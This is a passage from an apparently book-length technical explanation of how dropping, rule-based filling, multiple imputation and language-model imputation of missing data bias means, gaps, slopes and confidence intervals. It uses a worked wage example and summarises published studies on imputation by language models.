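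Deduplication can be worse in a table without an identifier. The wage table has one row per worker but only two columns, so two South workers on the same wage look like one worker entered twice. Suppose 100 South workers earn 15 euros, 100 earn 16, 100 earn 17 and 200 earn 26. Removing repeated rows would leave four South rows with a mean of 18.5.

### Functions that skip blanks

An assistant can leave the 200 workers out of an average without deleting their rows. The pandas function `mean` skips blanks by default, so a script that converts the wages to numbers, leaving blanks where it can't, and then averages them by region gets 30 for the North and 16 for the South. The table still has 1,000 rows, 500 of them in the South. Only a count of the wages used in each average would show that the South's is based on 300.

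Regression software usually deletes incomplete rows because it can't fit a model to missing values. In R, a language for statistics, the linear regression function does this by default, and the printed summary shows how many rows were deleted. statsmodels, a Python library, also drops them when the user writes the model as a formula, and its summary shows how many rows remain. A person who reads only an assistant's two-sentence answer doesn't see these summaries.

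Dropped rows matter most when someone compares models. Suppose a first model relates pay to region in all 1,000 rows, and a second also adjusts for education but drops 200 workers whose education is blank. If the regional gap shrinks, education may explain part of the gap, or the 200 dropped workers may have made it larger in the first model. Refitting the first model on the 800 complete rows would separate the effect of adjusting for education from the effect of dropping workers.

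### How large the error is

Let *m* be the share of values that are missing, *O* the mean of the observed values and *M* the mean of the missing ones. The true mean is a weighted average of the two, (1 − *m*)*O* + *mM*. Subtracting it from the complete-case mean, which is *O*, gives

error = *O* − (1 − *m*)*O* − *mM* = *m*(*O* − *M*).

In the South, 200 of 500 wages are missing. The observed mean is 16 and the missing mean is 26, so the error is 0.4 × (16 − 26) = −4. For the whole table, *m* is 0.2 and the observed mean is (500 × 30 + 300 × 16) / 800 = 24.75, so the error is 0.2 × (24.75 − 26) = −0.25.

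| Quantity | True value | After dropping 200 rows | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| North mean | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| South mean | 20 | 16 | −4 |
| Gap between regions | 10 | 14 | +4 |
| Overall mean | 25 | 24.75 | −0.25 |

The regional gap is 40% too large, but the overall mean is off by only 1% because the missing workers, who are well paid for the South, earn close to the average of the whole table. Someone who checks the cleaned file by comparing its overall average with last year's would probably not notice the error.

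The share of missing rows is therefore a poor guide to the damage. Losing 40% of a column introduces no error on average if the lost values resemble the rest, but even a 1% loss can matter a lot when values are very unequal. If 99% of households have a mean income of 40,000 euros and the missing 1% have a mean of 500,000, the complete-case mean is too low by 0.01 × 460,000, or 4,600 euros.

An analyst can count *m* but usually doesn't know *M*. A plausible range for *M* still gives a range for the answer. If hourly wages in the South lie between 12 and 40 euros, the true South mean lies between 0.6 × 16 + 0.4 × 12 = 14.4 and 0.6 × 16 + 0.4 × 40 = 25.6 euros. A user who saw such a wide range would want to know why 200 wages were missing, but nobody can calculate it without knowing that 40% of the South's wages had dropped out.

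Automatic alarms based on row counts have the same problem. *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (Khurana, 2026) describes a system in which fixed rules check the data after each agent runs its code. A step that removes at least 30% of the rows triggers a warning, and a loss of 90% is treated as critical. Khurana set the lower threshold to catch silent filters without flagging legitimate summaries, which also reduce the number of rows. Dropping the 200 workers would not trigger the row alarm because it removes only 20% of the table, even though it removes 40% of the rows for the South.

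The same rules include a warning if the share of blanks rises by 20 percentage points, and coercion alone would take the wage column from no blanks to exactly 20%. But if a single step coerces the wages and drops the rows, the blanks are gone before the check runs, and the step stays under both limits.

### When dropping rows does no harm

If values are missing completely at random, the remaining rows are a random sample of the full table. *O* and *M* then differ only by chance, and the complete-case mean is unbiased but less precise. A South mean based on 300 workers instead of 500 has a confidence interval about 29% wider, because the width is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size. For a large table with a few scattered gaps, deletion is a sensible choice, and it has the advantage of using only recorded values.

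Deletion can also be harmless when data are far from missing at random, depending on what the user wants to know. Suppose half the South's rows go missing, regardless of what those workers earn. The South mean stays at 20, apart from chance variation, so the gap between the regions stays at 10. The overall mean rises to (500 × 30 + 250 × 20) / 750 = 26.67, which is wrong, because the South now counts for less. The coerced wages instead distorted the gap and left the overall mean right.

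Regression estimates how the mean of an outcome, such as pay, varies with one or more predictors, such as region or experience. If the chance that a row is complete depends only on the predictors, a correctly specified model fitted to the complete rows still estimates the right relationship. This is because the complete rows are a fair sample of workers with the same predictor values, so the mean outcome is the same with or without the incomplete rows: E(*y* | *x*, *R* = 1) = E(*y* | *x*), where *y* is the outcome, *x* is the predictors, and *R* = 1 for a complete row.

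The rule covers even some data that are missing not at random in Rubin's sense. If people with long careers tend to leave the experience question blank, the gaps depend on the unseen values, but the user can still safely drop those rows from a regression of pay on experience. Conversely, deletion can mislead even when data are missing at random. In the clinic example, patients whose January blood pressure was not high stayed away in February. The February readings therefore come mostly from patients with high pressure, and their plain average is too high. Whether deletion is safe depends on the quantity the user wants as well as on the reason for the gaps.

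The condition that the model is correctly specified matters. For example, if pay rises steeply in the first ten years of a career and then levels off, a straight line fitted only to people with short careers will be too steep for everyone else.

### When the outcome decides who stays

The rule fails when the chance that a value is missing depends on the outcome. An example with six workers shows this. Two have 0 years of experience, two have 10 and two have 20.

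| Years of experience | Hourly wages | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 and 20 | 15 |
| 10 | 15 and 25 | 20 |
| 20 | 20 and 30 | 25 |

Pay rises by 5 euros per decade of experience, a slope of 0.5 euros a year. If both workers with 20 years of experience are missing from the data, mean pay at the two remaining experience levels is 15 and 20 euros. The slope is still 0.5, but average pay falls from 20 to 17.5 euros.

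Suppose instead that the rows with wages of 25 or more drop out, perhaps because high earners declined to answer. Both workers without experience stay, but only the lower-paid worker remains at 10 years and at 20. The four remaining points are (0, 10), (0, 20), (10, 15) and (20, 20), with a mean experience of 7.5 years and a mean wage of 16.25. The products of the deviations from these means sum to 62.5, and the squared deviations in experience sum to 275. The least-squares slope is therefore 62.5/275, or about 0.23, which is less than half the true slope. It is too low because the dropped rows belong to the higher-paid workers among those with experience.

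Selection on the outcome alone weakens a slope in this way but doesn't create one where none exists. Selection can create a slope if it depends on the outcome in one group but not in another. The coerced wages were selected this way, because high earners lost their values only in the South. If the North had also averaged 20 euros, dropping the 200 rows would have produced a gap of 4 euros between two equal regions.

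One useful exception is the odds ratio for outcomes with two values. Suppose 40 of 100 exposed people and 20 of 100 unexposed people fall ill. The odds of illness are 40 to 60 in the first group and 20 to 80 in the second, so the odds ratio is about 2.67. If half of the ill people in each group are missing from the data, the odds become 20 to 60 and 10 to 80, and their ratio is still about 2.67, but the difference between the groups' illness rates falls from 20 percentage points to about 14. Medical researchers rely on the unchanged odds ratio when they recruit patients and healthy people separately.

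### Missing cases and a missing year

England lost part of its COVID-19 data in autumn 2020 without any AI involved. On 4 October, Public Health England, the agency that then compiled the figures, announced that its daily totals had omitted 15,841 positive cases between 25 September and 2 October because some files of test results had exceeded a maximum size. BBC News reported the next day that the agency had been loading results into templates in an old Excel format, which holds about 65,000 rows. Each case took up several rows, so a template could hold only about 1,400 cases, and any further cases were left out.

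The omission changed the shape of the epidemic curve as well as its height. From 29 September to 2 October, the published UK totals were 7,143, 7,108, 6,914 and 6,968, which looks like a plateau. In Public Health England's breakdown, 1,415, 3,049, 4,133 and 4,786 of the missing cases belong to those four days. Adding them gives 8,558, 10,157, 11,047 and 11,754. A row limit removes more cases as case numbers rise, so the published totals did not show the increase.

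The agency said that everyone affected had received their test result as normal. However, contact tracers did not receive the outstanding cases until 3 October, up to eight days late. The raw results existed throughout, and comparing the number of cases that laboratories sent with the number in the published total would have exposed the gap on the first day.

*Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2026), a study of silent errors, describes an AI agent that lost a whole year of data when it combined its sources with an inner join. The join ran successfully, and the agent carried on without noticing the loss. In a second run, under the runtime the paper proposes, the agent's inspection of the data stayed on record and revealed the missing year, and the agent then repaired the analysis.

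The output can still look normal after a join drops a row. Suppose an agent joins a table of ten years of sales to a table that skips 2020, and the join drops that year. If sales were 40 in 2020 and 100 in every other year, the joined table gives a mean of 100, but the true mean is 94. The joined table has the right columns and nine correct rows, and a chart of it may draw a straight line from 2019 to 2021.

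A join that matches nothing is easier to catch, since an empty table is obviously suspicious. Yan and colleagues' runtime returns diagnostics in that case but leaves the agent to decide whether the empty result is valid. A join that loses one year in ten still returns plenty of rows, so to detect the loss, a person or an automated check has to compare the years in the result with the years it should contain.

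## Gaps filled by a rule

A script can fill the 200 blank wages instead of dropping them. In pandas, the single line `df["wage"].fillna(df["wage"].mean())` puts the column's average into every blank. The filled table has all 1,000 rows and no missing values, so counting rows or blanks would not show that any wages had been filled in.

### What each fill assumes

Filling with zero assumes that a blank means "none". That is right for a shop's sales on a day it was closed, but wrong for the wage of someone who has a job. Blanks can also count as zero without a fill command, because pandas treats them as zero in sums, according to its *Working with missing data*. Adding up the coerced wage column gives a total wage bill of 19,800 euros an hour, when the true total is 25,000.

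Filling gaps with the mean assumes that the missing values have the same average as the recorded ones. Analysts often prefer the median for skewed columns such as income, because a few very large values hardly affect it. But filling with the median changes the mean of such a column even if the gaps are completely random. If four households have incomes of 20,000, 20,000, 20,000 and 100,000 euros, the mean is 40,000 and the median is 20,000. Filling in a fifth household's missing income with the median lowers the mean to 36,000.

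The usual way to fill in a missing label is to use the most common value, which raised the share of permanent contracts from 62% to 70% in the earlier example. This works less well for numbers, because the most common wage in a firm may be the legal minimum even if most of the staff earn more.

Carrying the last value forward, which pandas does with `ffill`, fills a gap with the value from the row above, on the assumption that nothing changed in between. This is correct for a column that staff fill in only when the value changes, such as a customer's address. Researchers have also used it for patients who drop out of clinical trials, repeating each patient's last recorded score for the rest of the study. Van Buuren's *1.3 Ad-hoc solutions* reports that the US Food and Drug Administration traditionally preferred this method and considered it conservative, but that later work found it could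 bias results in either direction, even when values are missing completely at random. In 2010 a National Research Council panel advised against using it as the main approach unless its assumptions are scientifically justified.

The method can make a useless drug for a progressive disease look effective. Suppose patients lose 2 points a month on a memory test, with or without treatment, and so lose 24 points in a year. Half the patients on the drug leave after six months because of side effects, and the analyst carries their last scores forward, so they appear to lose only 12. The average loss in the drug group is then 18 points, 6 less than the 24 in a comparison group that nobody left.

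Interpolation draws a line between the recorded values on either side of a gap. It suits quantities that change smoothly, such as temperature over a few hours. The default method in pandas treats the values as equally spaced, whatever their dates. In an example from the documentation, a series has the value 8 on 1 January, a blank on 2 January and the value 2 on 4 January. The default fills in 5, halfway between the two, but taking the dates into account gives 6. Pandas repeats the last recorded value to the end of the column, because there is no later value to draw a line to.

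More elaborate curves can do worse than a straight line. The same documentation suggests the "barycentric" method for series that grow at an increasing rate. One of its example columns runs 0.25, blank, blank, 4, 12.2, 14.4. A straight line fills the gaps with 1.5 and 2.75, while the barycentric method fills them with −7.66 and −4.515, although every recorded value is positive.

Carrying forward and interpolation both need rows in a meaningful order. Suppose the 200 blanks in the wage file come directly after the North workers, the last North worker earns 30 euros and the next recorded South worker earns 16. Carrying forward gives all 200 South workers a wage of 30, so the South mean becomes 21.6 and the regional gap 8.4. Interpolation gives them wages that fall evenly from 30 to 16, for a gap of 11.2. If the blanks were at the end of the file, after a South worker earning 16 euros, both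 methods would give a gap of 14.

### The wage table filled three ways

Zero and the two obvious means do not depend on the order of the rows.

| Fill for the 200 blanks | South mean | Gap between regions | Overall mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| the true wages, which average 26 | 20 | 10 | 25 |
| zero | 9.6 | 20.4 | 19.8 |
| 16, the mean of the recorded South wages | 16 | 14 | 23 |
| 24.75, the mean of all recorded wages | 19.5 | 10.5 | 24.75 |

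Filling the missing values with the South's own mean gives the same gap as dropping the rows, but it makes the overall mean worse. The mean is 23 euros instead of 24.75, because the fill puts 200 workers who are well paid for the South back into the average at 16 euros each.

Filling the missing wages with the overall mean, the crudest option, gives the most accurate estimate of the gap. An assistant that did this would report a gap of 10.5 euros, which is close to the gap in the true wages. The one-line command above also uses the overall mean, since a script has to group the rows by region before it can fill them with regional means.

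This is luck. If a share *m* of a group's values is missing and a script fills them all with one number, the error in the group's mean is

error = *m* × (fill value − true mean of the missing values).

Here it is 0.4 × (24.75 − 26) = −0.5. The fill value depends only on the recorded wages. If the 200 lost wages had averaged 16 euros, like the rest of the South, the true gap would have been 14 euros, but the gap after filling would still have been 10.5. In both cases, the fill pulls the South's average 3.5 euros towards the overall average. This happens to help in the wage example because coercion had removed the wages of better-paid workers.

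Filling missing values with the overall mean can shrink differences between groups. Suppose wages average 30 in the North and 20 in the South, and 40% of the values in each region are missing completely at random. If a script fills them with the overall mean of 25, the North mean becomes 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 25 = 28 and the South mean becomes 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 25 = 22. The gap between the regions falls from 10 to 6.

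Filling a blank makes sense only once someone has checked that the value is really missing, and these 200 wages are not.

### Precision that the data do not support

A standard error measures how far an estimate would typically vary from one sample to another, and it sets the width of the confidence interval. Suppose the 500 South workers are a sample from a larger workforce. A script fills the 200 blank wages with 16, the mean of the 300 recorded wages, and a statistics package calculates a standard error from all 500 values.

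Let *S* be the sum of the squared differences between the recorded wages and their mean. The usual standard error for a mean of *n* values is √(*S* / (*n*(*n* − 1))). Every filled value equals the mean, so it adds zero to *S* and leaves the mean where it was. Only *n* changes, from 300 to 500. The new standard error divided by the old one is therefore

√((300 × 299) / (500 × 499)) ≈ 0.60.

If the recorded wages have a standard deviation of 4 euros, the 300 real values support a standard error of 0.23 euros, but calculating it from the filled column gives 0.14. The 95% confidence interval narrows from 15.5–16.5 to 15.7–16.3. Both intervals miss the true mean of 20, but the filled column makes the estimate look more precise.

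In a large table the ratio is close to 1 − *m*, so the more values are missing, the more the fill exaggerates the precision of the result. This happens even in the best case for mean filling, when the gaps are completely random and the mean is unbiased. With 40% of values missing, an interval that should extend 1.96 standard errors to each side extends only about 1.18. Its coverage, the share of such intervals that contain the true value, falls from 95% to about 76%. When no difference exists, a test at the 5% level would then find one almost a quarter of the time.

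### Correlations and slopes

Mean filling also changes the relationship between columns, by an amount that depends on which column has the gaps. In the simplest case, column *x* has no gaps and a share *m* of column *y* is missing completely at random. If *S*ₓₓ and *S*ᵧᵧ are the sums of squared deviations in the complete data, and *S*ₓᵧ is the sum of the products of the two deviations, the correlation is *S*ₓᵧ / √(*S*ₓₓ*S*ᵧᵧ).

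After the fill, a share *m* of the rows have a *y* exactly at the mean. Their deviation in *y* is zero, so they contribute nothing to *S*ᵧᵧ or to *S*ₓᵧ, and on average both sums fall to (1 − *m*) times their full value. *S*ₓₓ stays the same because *x* is complete. The correlation becomes

(1 − *m*)*S*ₓᵧ / √(*S*ₓₓ × (1 − *m*)*S*ᵧᵧ) = √(1 − *m*) × the original correlation.

A regression slope is *S*ₓᵧ divided by the sum of squares of the predictor. Filling the outcome *y* multiplies the numerator by (1 − *m*) and leaves the denominator unchanged, so the slope shrinks by the same factor. Filling the predictor instead multiplies both by (1 − *m*), so the factor cancels and the slope equals the one from the complete rows.

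The six workers from the earlier example show both results. Their pay rose by 0.5 euros per year of experience. Suppose the higher of the two wages is missing at each level of experience. The recorded wages are then 10, 15 and 20 euros for 0, 10 and 20 years, with a mean of 15. Filling the three blanks with 15 gives average wages of 12.5, 15 and 17.5 at the three levels. With half the wages missing, the slope has halved to 0.25. If the same three workers' years of experience had been missing instead, filling them with the mean of 10 years would have left the slope at 0.5.

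The regional pay gap shrank from 10 to 6 when 40% of all wages were missing at random and the script filled them with the overall mean. The gap shrank as a slope would, because region is a predictor with two values and pay is the outcome.

Van Buuren's example with real measurements closely matches the formulas. In daily air readings from May to September 1973, 24% of the ozone values are missing. Filling them with the mean lowers the standard deviation of ozone from 33 to 28.7 and its correlation with sunlight from 0.35 to 0.3. Multiplying the original figures by √(1 − 0.24), or 0.87, predicts 28.8 and 0.31. The example also fills some gaps in the sunlight column, so an exact match would be a coincidence.

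The slope stays unchanged only in a regression with a single predictor. If an analyst compares pay between regions and adjusts for experience, filling in the average experience for 40% of the workers weakens the adjustment, much as wrong labels in a control variable do.

### Filling with predictions

A more careful script might predict each missing value from the other columns, for example by fitting a regression of ozone on sunlight and replacing each missing ozone value with the value on the fitted line. This uses more information and can give unbiased means and slopes when the values are missing at random and the model is correct.

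Regression filling puts every filled point exactly on the fitted line, while real measurements scatter around it. In van Buuren's data, this raises the correlation between ozone and sunlight from 0.35 to 0.39. He calls regression filling, including its modern machine-learning versions, probably the most dangerous of the simple methods, because it seems to preserve the relationships in the data while artificially strengthening them. Mean filling tends to weaken those relationships instead.

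Adding random scatter to each prediction largely restores the correlation. The scatter can produce impossible values, such as a negative concentration in the ozone example. The standard error also remains too small, because the software still counts every filled value as a measurement.

Tests of imputation often measure the wrong property. *Large Language Models for Missing Data Imputation* (Mangussi, Pereira and colleagues, 2026) scores methods by the root mean square error between the filled and true values. This is sensible if someone needs the individual values, but it favours fills without scatter. Suppose half of a firm's workers earn 10 euros and half earn 30. Filling every gap with the mean, 20, gives an error of 10, while drawing each fill at random from the recorded wages gives about 14. Yet the random draws preserve the spread of wages, and the mean fill invents a group of workers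 who earn 20 euros. Van Buuren, in *12.1 Some dangers, some do's and some don'ts*, accordingly advises analysts not to treat predictions as imputations.

### Where a simple fill is good enough

Some users want to predict an outcome for each new case rather than estimate a mean or a slope. A bank scoring loan applications, for example, mainly needs accurate scores. For prediction, scikit-learn's *8.4. Imputation of missing values*, the guide to a widely used Python library for machine learning, describes filling gaps with a constant, the mean or the most common value as a strong baseline that takes little computation. According to the guide, more elaborate methods often improve predictions only slightly. It also recommends adding a column that marks which values were missing, since the gaps may be informative. For example, applicants who leave out their income may differ from those who state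 it.

Filling missing values with the column mean may work well for a prediction model but badly for a pay comparison on the same table. An assistant asked only to "handle the missing values" can't tell which use the user has in mind.

Assistants seem to favour simple fills. In *Lost in the Pipeline*, Spreafico, Tassini and colleagues (2025) gave several language models a 100-row table of US property sales with planted errors and asked for imputation. The general-purpose models, which date from 2024 and early 2025, suggested methods that the researchers judged generally appropriate, but rarely advanced ones. The scoring was lenient on this point, since a valid fill, such as the same standard method for every column, earned 80% of the accuracy score, and choosing the best method earned the other 20%. The models also struggled to recognise placeholders such as −1 as missing. A placeholder left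 in the column distorts any mean that a script uses to fill the real blanks.

A rule-based fill can enter a table even when the user expects something else. Mangussi and colleagues asked language models to supply missing values. If a model failed to return a usable table after three attempts, their code filled the gaps with the mean. With the small model GPT-4.1-Nano, this happened in 14.94% of cases on synthetic data, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3.0 Flash never triggered the fallback. The paper reports the rule and how often it applied, but a commercial tool built the same way could return a table that mixes model-generated values with means and doesn't mark which are which.

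### Multiple imputation

The standard remedy for false precision is multiple imputation, in which the analyst fills the gaps several times, analyses each completed table and combines the results. Van Buuren explains in *1.4 Multiple imputation in a nutshell* that each filled value is drawn from a range of plausible values, while the recorded values stay the same in every version.

The differences between versions show how much the missing values matter. If a survey respondent can walk but did not say whether they can get up from a chair, the answer filled in will be yes in nearly every version. If a woman's height is missing and little else is known about her, the heights filled in will vary widely.

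Donald Rubin worked out how to combine the results. Let *M* now stand for the number of fills. The final estimate is the average of the *M* estimates, and its variance, the square of its standard error, is

*T* = *W* + (1 + 1/*M*)*B*.

*W* is the average of the variances from the separate analyses. It measures the uncertainty from having a sample instead of the whole population. *B* is the variance between the *M* estimates, which comes from not knowing the missing values. The extra *B*/*M* is included because the average of only *M* estimates would change if the missing values were drawn again.

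Suppose an analyst fills the South wages five times, drawing from the distribution of the recorded South wages, and gets South means of 15.8, 15.9, 16.0, 16.1 and 16.2. The pooled mean is 16. With a standard deviation of 4 euros, *W* is 4² / 500 = 0.032. The squared differences from 16 add up to 0.10, so *B* is 0.10 / (*M* − 1) = 0.10 / 4 = 0.025. Then *T* = 0.032 + 1.2 × 0.025 = 0.062, and the standard error is its square root, 0.25 euros. With many more fills, the pooled standard error would settle close to the 0.23 euros calculated from the 300 recorded wages alone, whereas filling the gaps with the mean gave 0.14 euros.

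In this example, multiple imputation takes more work than dropping the rows and gives the same answer. It gains precision when other columns carry information about the missing values. If the file also held last year's wages, the imputation could use them, and the estimates would vary less between versions.

Missing values can account for a large part of the uncertainty. In *2.3 Why and when multiple imputation works*, van Buuren fits a regression of body mass index on age for 25 people, using ten fills. For the slope, *W* is 0.906 and *B* is 0.238, so the total variance *T* is about 1.17, and 22% of it comes from the missing data. Van Buuren notes that when this share exceeds half, the method of filling the gaps influences the result more than the analysis does. Researchers used to make 3, 5 or 10 fills, but he now suggests more, such as 50.

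### What multiple imputation assumes

The method usually assumes that values are missing at random given the columns used to fill them. The coerced wages break this assumption, so every fill comes from the lower-paid South workers. The pooled South mean is 16, with an interval from about 15.5 to 16.5, far below the true mean of 20. Rubin's formula accounts for uncertainty about missing values that resemble the recorded ones, but it does not correct the error that arises when they differ.

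An analyst who suspects such a difference can add it to the filled values and check how much the result changes. Adding 5 euros to every filled wage raises the South mean to 18, and adding 10 raises it to 20. The analyst cannot tell from the data which adjustment is right, but someone who knows the payroll might.

The model that produces the fills must also include the relationships that the later analysis will estimate. If it leaves out region, it will draw the South's missing wages from those of all regions, and the gap will again average about 10.5, even with a respected method. The same applies to curved relationships, effects that differ between groups, and ratios like the one in the cholesterol study.

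Finally, the fills must vary enough to reflect two sources of uncertainty. Individual wages scatter around any prediction, and the prediction is uncertain because it is estimated from a limited number of recorded wages. If the draws include only the scatter, *B* is too small and the confidence interval is too narrow.

### Why a single filled table is not enough

A user who asks for a clean file normally gets one table, with one value in each cell. Nobody can calculate *B* from that table, because a single estimate has no variance between fills, and the formula would divide by *M* − 1 = 0. Any software the user opens the file in will report only the equivalent of *W*, so the standard errors will be too small even if the assistant used an excellent method to choose the values.

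Averaging several fills into one table doesn't solve this. In a small health dataset in van Buuren's *5.1 Workflow*, the correlation between high blood pressure and cholesterol is 0.381 in the averaged table but averages 0.299 across the separately filled tables. Van Buuren quotes Dempster and Rubin's 1983 warning that such a table can "lull the user into the pleasurable state of believing that the data are complete".

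A script may also do less than the name of its method implies. MICE is a popular R program for multiple imputation. Scikit-learn's `IterativeImputer` was inspired by it but returns one filled table by default. A Python script can produce several by setting `sample_posterior=True` and running the imputer repeatedly with different random seeds. Mangussi and colleagues, for instance, used scikit-learn for the method they call MICE, and a single fill was enough for comparing filled values with true ones. A user who reads "I imputed the missing wages with MICE" could reasonably assume that the standard errors account for the gaps, even though the script may have filled each gap only once.

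To preserve the uncertainty, an assistant would have to return all the imputed versions of the data with the pooled result, or leave the cells blank and report the estimate separately. Marking the filled cells is easier and at least lets the user remove the fills and start again. Scikit-learn's imputers can add such markers, but the option is off by default.

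## Values written by the language model

A language model can write values for the 200 blank wages itself instead of using a script that anyone can rerun, such as one that fills every blank with 16. If asked for a complete table, it might put 16.40 in one South worker's row and 17.10 in the next, even if the user did not want the blanks filled.

A model can also change values that were never missing. If it returns the cleaned table as text instead of running code on the file, it has to retype every cell and may alter or lose some.

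### Filling in survey answers

Holtdirk, Ahnert and colleagues (2026), in *Imputation of Public Opinion Data with Large Language Models*, tested how well models fill blank cells in surveys. Most of their data come from the American Trends Panel, a US survey by the Pew Research Center. For each of 140 opinion questions, they took 500 people's answers and deleted half. They made the gaps completely random (MCAR), dependent on each person's political ideology (MAR) or dependent on the deleted answer itself (MNAR).

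The researchers then gave a model each person's survey data, such as age, income, religion and ideology, and the model assigned a probability to every possible answer. They drew five values for each missing answer from these probabilities. Using the filled-in data, they estimated the regression slope between the answer and political ideology, pooled the results with Rubin's formula, and compared the pooled slope with the slope among everyone who had answered the question.

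In some runs the model was given only the one person's details, and in others it was also given the records of 10 or 100 similar people who had answered. The table compares two of the six models with complete-case analysis and standard multiple imputation using the MICE program. The error and width are medians for values missing completely at random.

| Treatment of the gaps | Error | Interval width | Coverage, MCAR | Coverage, MAR | Coverage, MNAR |
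|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete-case analysis | 0.040 | 0.231 | 95.7% | 91.4% | 88.6% |
| MICE | 0.038 | 0.232 | 95.7% | 95.4% | 88.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b, no examples | 0.045 | 0.181 | 76.3% | 65.1% | 77.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b, 100 examples | 0.035 | 0.194 | 90.6% | 88.2% | 87.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, no examples | 0.064 | 0.183 | 63.6% | 59.6% | 68.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, 100 examples | 0.036 | 0.205 | 84.3% | 78.2% | 84.6% |

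Without examples, coverage for the six models ranged from 54% to 76% when the gaps were completely random, compared with 95.7% when the incomplete rows were deleted. Such gaps do not bias an analysis, so the models' fills were unnecessary and made the results worse.

Examples from the same survey helped a lot. With 100 examples, gpt-oss-120b had about the same error as MICE, though its coverage was still lower. It took about 15 minutes per question on specialised hardware, while the statistical methods took seconds, mostly on a laptop. An assistant that fills in a few blanks in a chat may well have no such examples selected for it.

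All six are open-weight models, which researchers can download and run, and none has more than 120 billion parameters. Stronger commercial models might do better. The study also tests only one kind of result, a slope between two columns, with missing values in one column at a time.

### Why reasonable values give wrong intervals

Values written by a language model can make a confidence interval too narrow and put its centre in the wrong place, even when each value looks sensible. Either problem can cause the interval to miss the true value.

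If a model fills the 200 blank South wages with numbers that average 17 euros and vary about as much as the recorded ones, the South mean becomes (300 × 16 + 200 × 17) / 500 = 16.4. A careful user might ask for the fills five times to do multiple imputation. But the output is nearly repeatable at a low temperature, such as the 0.1 that Mangussi and colleagues used, so the five South means might be 16.36, 16.40, 16.40, 16.40 and 16.44.

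With a standard deviation of 4 euros, *W* in Rubin's formula is 0.032 and *B* is 0.0008. The standard error is √(0.032 + 1.2 × 0.0008), or 0.18 euros, and the 95% interval runs from about 16.0 to 16.8, which excludes the true mean of 20. *B* measures only how much the model's answers differ from each other, so it doesn't capture an error they all share.

More varied draws help with the width. Holtdirk and colleagues also tested TabPFN, a model trained on tables instead of prose. In their trials to choose its settings, always filling in the most likely answer gave 42% coverage. Drawing answers in proportion to their probabilities raised coverage to 90%, with no other change to the model.

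But wider intervals would not have fixed the language models' results. When given no examples, the models produced intervals roughly four-fifths as wide as those from complete-case analysis. If their estimates had been right on average and had varied as much as the complete-case ones, intervals of that width would still have contained the true value about 88% of the time. They contained it much less often, so many must have been in the wrong place.

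Holtdirk and colleagues repeated the whole procedure 100 times for two questions with Qwen3-30B-A3B. One asked how being ambitious affects a woman's chances of getting a top executive position in business. With completely random gaps and 100 examples, the estimated slope was too low by 0.141 on average. The intervals extended only about 0.10 to each side, and the estimates had a standard deviation of about 0.05 across runs. If the estimates were normally distributed, an interval would contain the true slope about 20% of the time, and the observed rate was 19%. The intervals were the right width for the variation between runs, so the misses came from bias. Deleting the incomplete rows gave 95% coverage on the same question.

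The model did well on the other question, which asked how often people come across altered or made-up videos and images. Its intervals had 96% coverage and were narrower than those from MICE, which reached 93%. A user could not tell from a filled column which of the two cases they have.

Coverage depended on the subject of the survey. Averaged over all types of gap, coverage with 100 examples fell to 76% for gpt-oss-120b and 50% for Qwen3-30B-A3B on the worst of the 14 survey waves. The lowest values were on the waves about race in America and about gender and leadership. The lowest coverage for MICE was 86%. A statistical method uses only the numbers in the table, but a language model also uses the wording of the question, so what it learned about the subject in training affects the values it fills in.

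This outside knowledge can also help when whether an answer is missing depends on the answer itself. The remaining answers are then a distorted sample, and every method that learns from them reproduces the distortion. In that setting, model fills without examples came closest to the true overall distribution of answers. Their coverage was still among the lowest, because fills can match the overall percentages and still assign answers to the wrong people. With 100 examples, gpt-oss-120b had a median error of 0.048 in the same setting, clearly better than the 0.062 from complete-case analysis and about the same as MICE.

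The coerced wages are an example of this, since any method that learns from the recorded South wages will estimate them at about 16 euros. A model that had learned elsewhere that one large employer in the South pays 26 euros could do better. But it could equally have learned something false or out of date, and nobody could check this from the table.

### Recall or inference?

A model may fill a cell correctly because the same table was in its training data. Mangussi and colleagues suspected this, so they compared models on two kinds of data. To get tables that were probably in the training data, they asked Google's Gemini to suggest 20 public datasets, and it listed standard ones such as Iris, a table of flower measurements used in many tutorials. They also used software to generate nine synthetic tables, which no model could have been trained on.

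The researchers deleted 5%, 10% or 20% of the values and measured how far the filled-in values were from the originals, relative to each column's range, so lower numbers are better. The figures below for public tables are averages across the three deletion rates.

| Method | Public, MCAR | Public, MAR | Public, MNAR | Synthetic, MCAR | Synthetic, MAR | Synthetic, MNAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
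| MICE | 0.226 | 0.245 | 0.447 | 0.169 | 0.160 | 0.429 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0.172 | 0.182 | 0.358 | 0.225 | 0.257 | 0.433 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 0.169 | 0.215 | 0.322 | 0.208 | 0.239 | 0.422 |

On the public tables, both language models beat MICE for every type of gap. On the synthetic tables, MICE did better than both models for MCAR and MAR gaps, and all three performed about equally for MNAR gaps. This reversal is clear, but the exact margins on the synthetic tables are unreliable because results varied a lot among the nine tables.

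Mangussi and colleagues conclude that the models' advantage does not carry over to synthetic or private data, but they tested no private dataset. The columns of a synthetic table, unlike those of a company's payroll, have no real-world meaning. A model that has never seen a particular hospital's records may still have learned that blood pressure tends to rise with age, but that knowledge is useless for a column of computer-generated numbers. The experiment therefore can't show whether the models' advantage comes from memory of particular rows or from general knowledge about the world.

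In the same paper, at least one language model beat all the traditional methods in every setting on seven public tables, including Iris, the Wine dataset and the Cleveland heart disease data. Memory of those tables would explain this result. But no language model ever beat the traditional methods on the Wisconsin breast cancer data, which is about as familiar to machine-learning students as Iris. The researchers attribute this to their procedure, which showed the models 40 rows and 10 columns at a time and so split that table into nine pieces for each round of testing.

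Surveys that appeared after a model's training ended offer a cleaner test, because the columns have meaning but the model can't have read the answers. Holtdirk and colleagues tried several. With 100 examples, gpt-oss-120b, whose training data end in June 2024, kept coverage of at least 90% on a US health survey from the second half of that year. Most of the model-based methods did worse on a 2025 German election survey than on its 2021 edition, and worse than MICE on two later waves of the American panel. Both waves were about US politics, though, so the subject may explain the poor results there.

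A model may score well on Iris because it has memorized the dataset, in which case its score doesn't show how well it will fill in missing values in an unpublished payroll. If it has instead learned how such quantities usually relate, some of the skill should transfer, except where the firm or region is unusual, as the employer in the wage file is.

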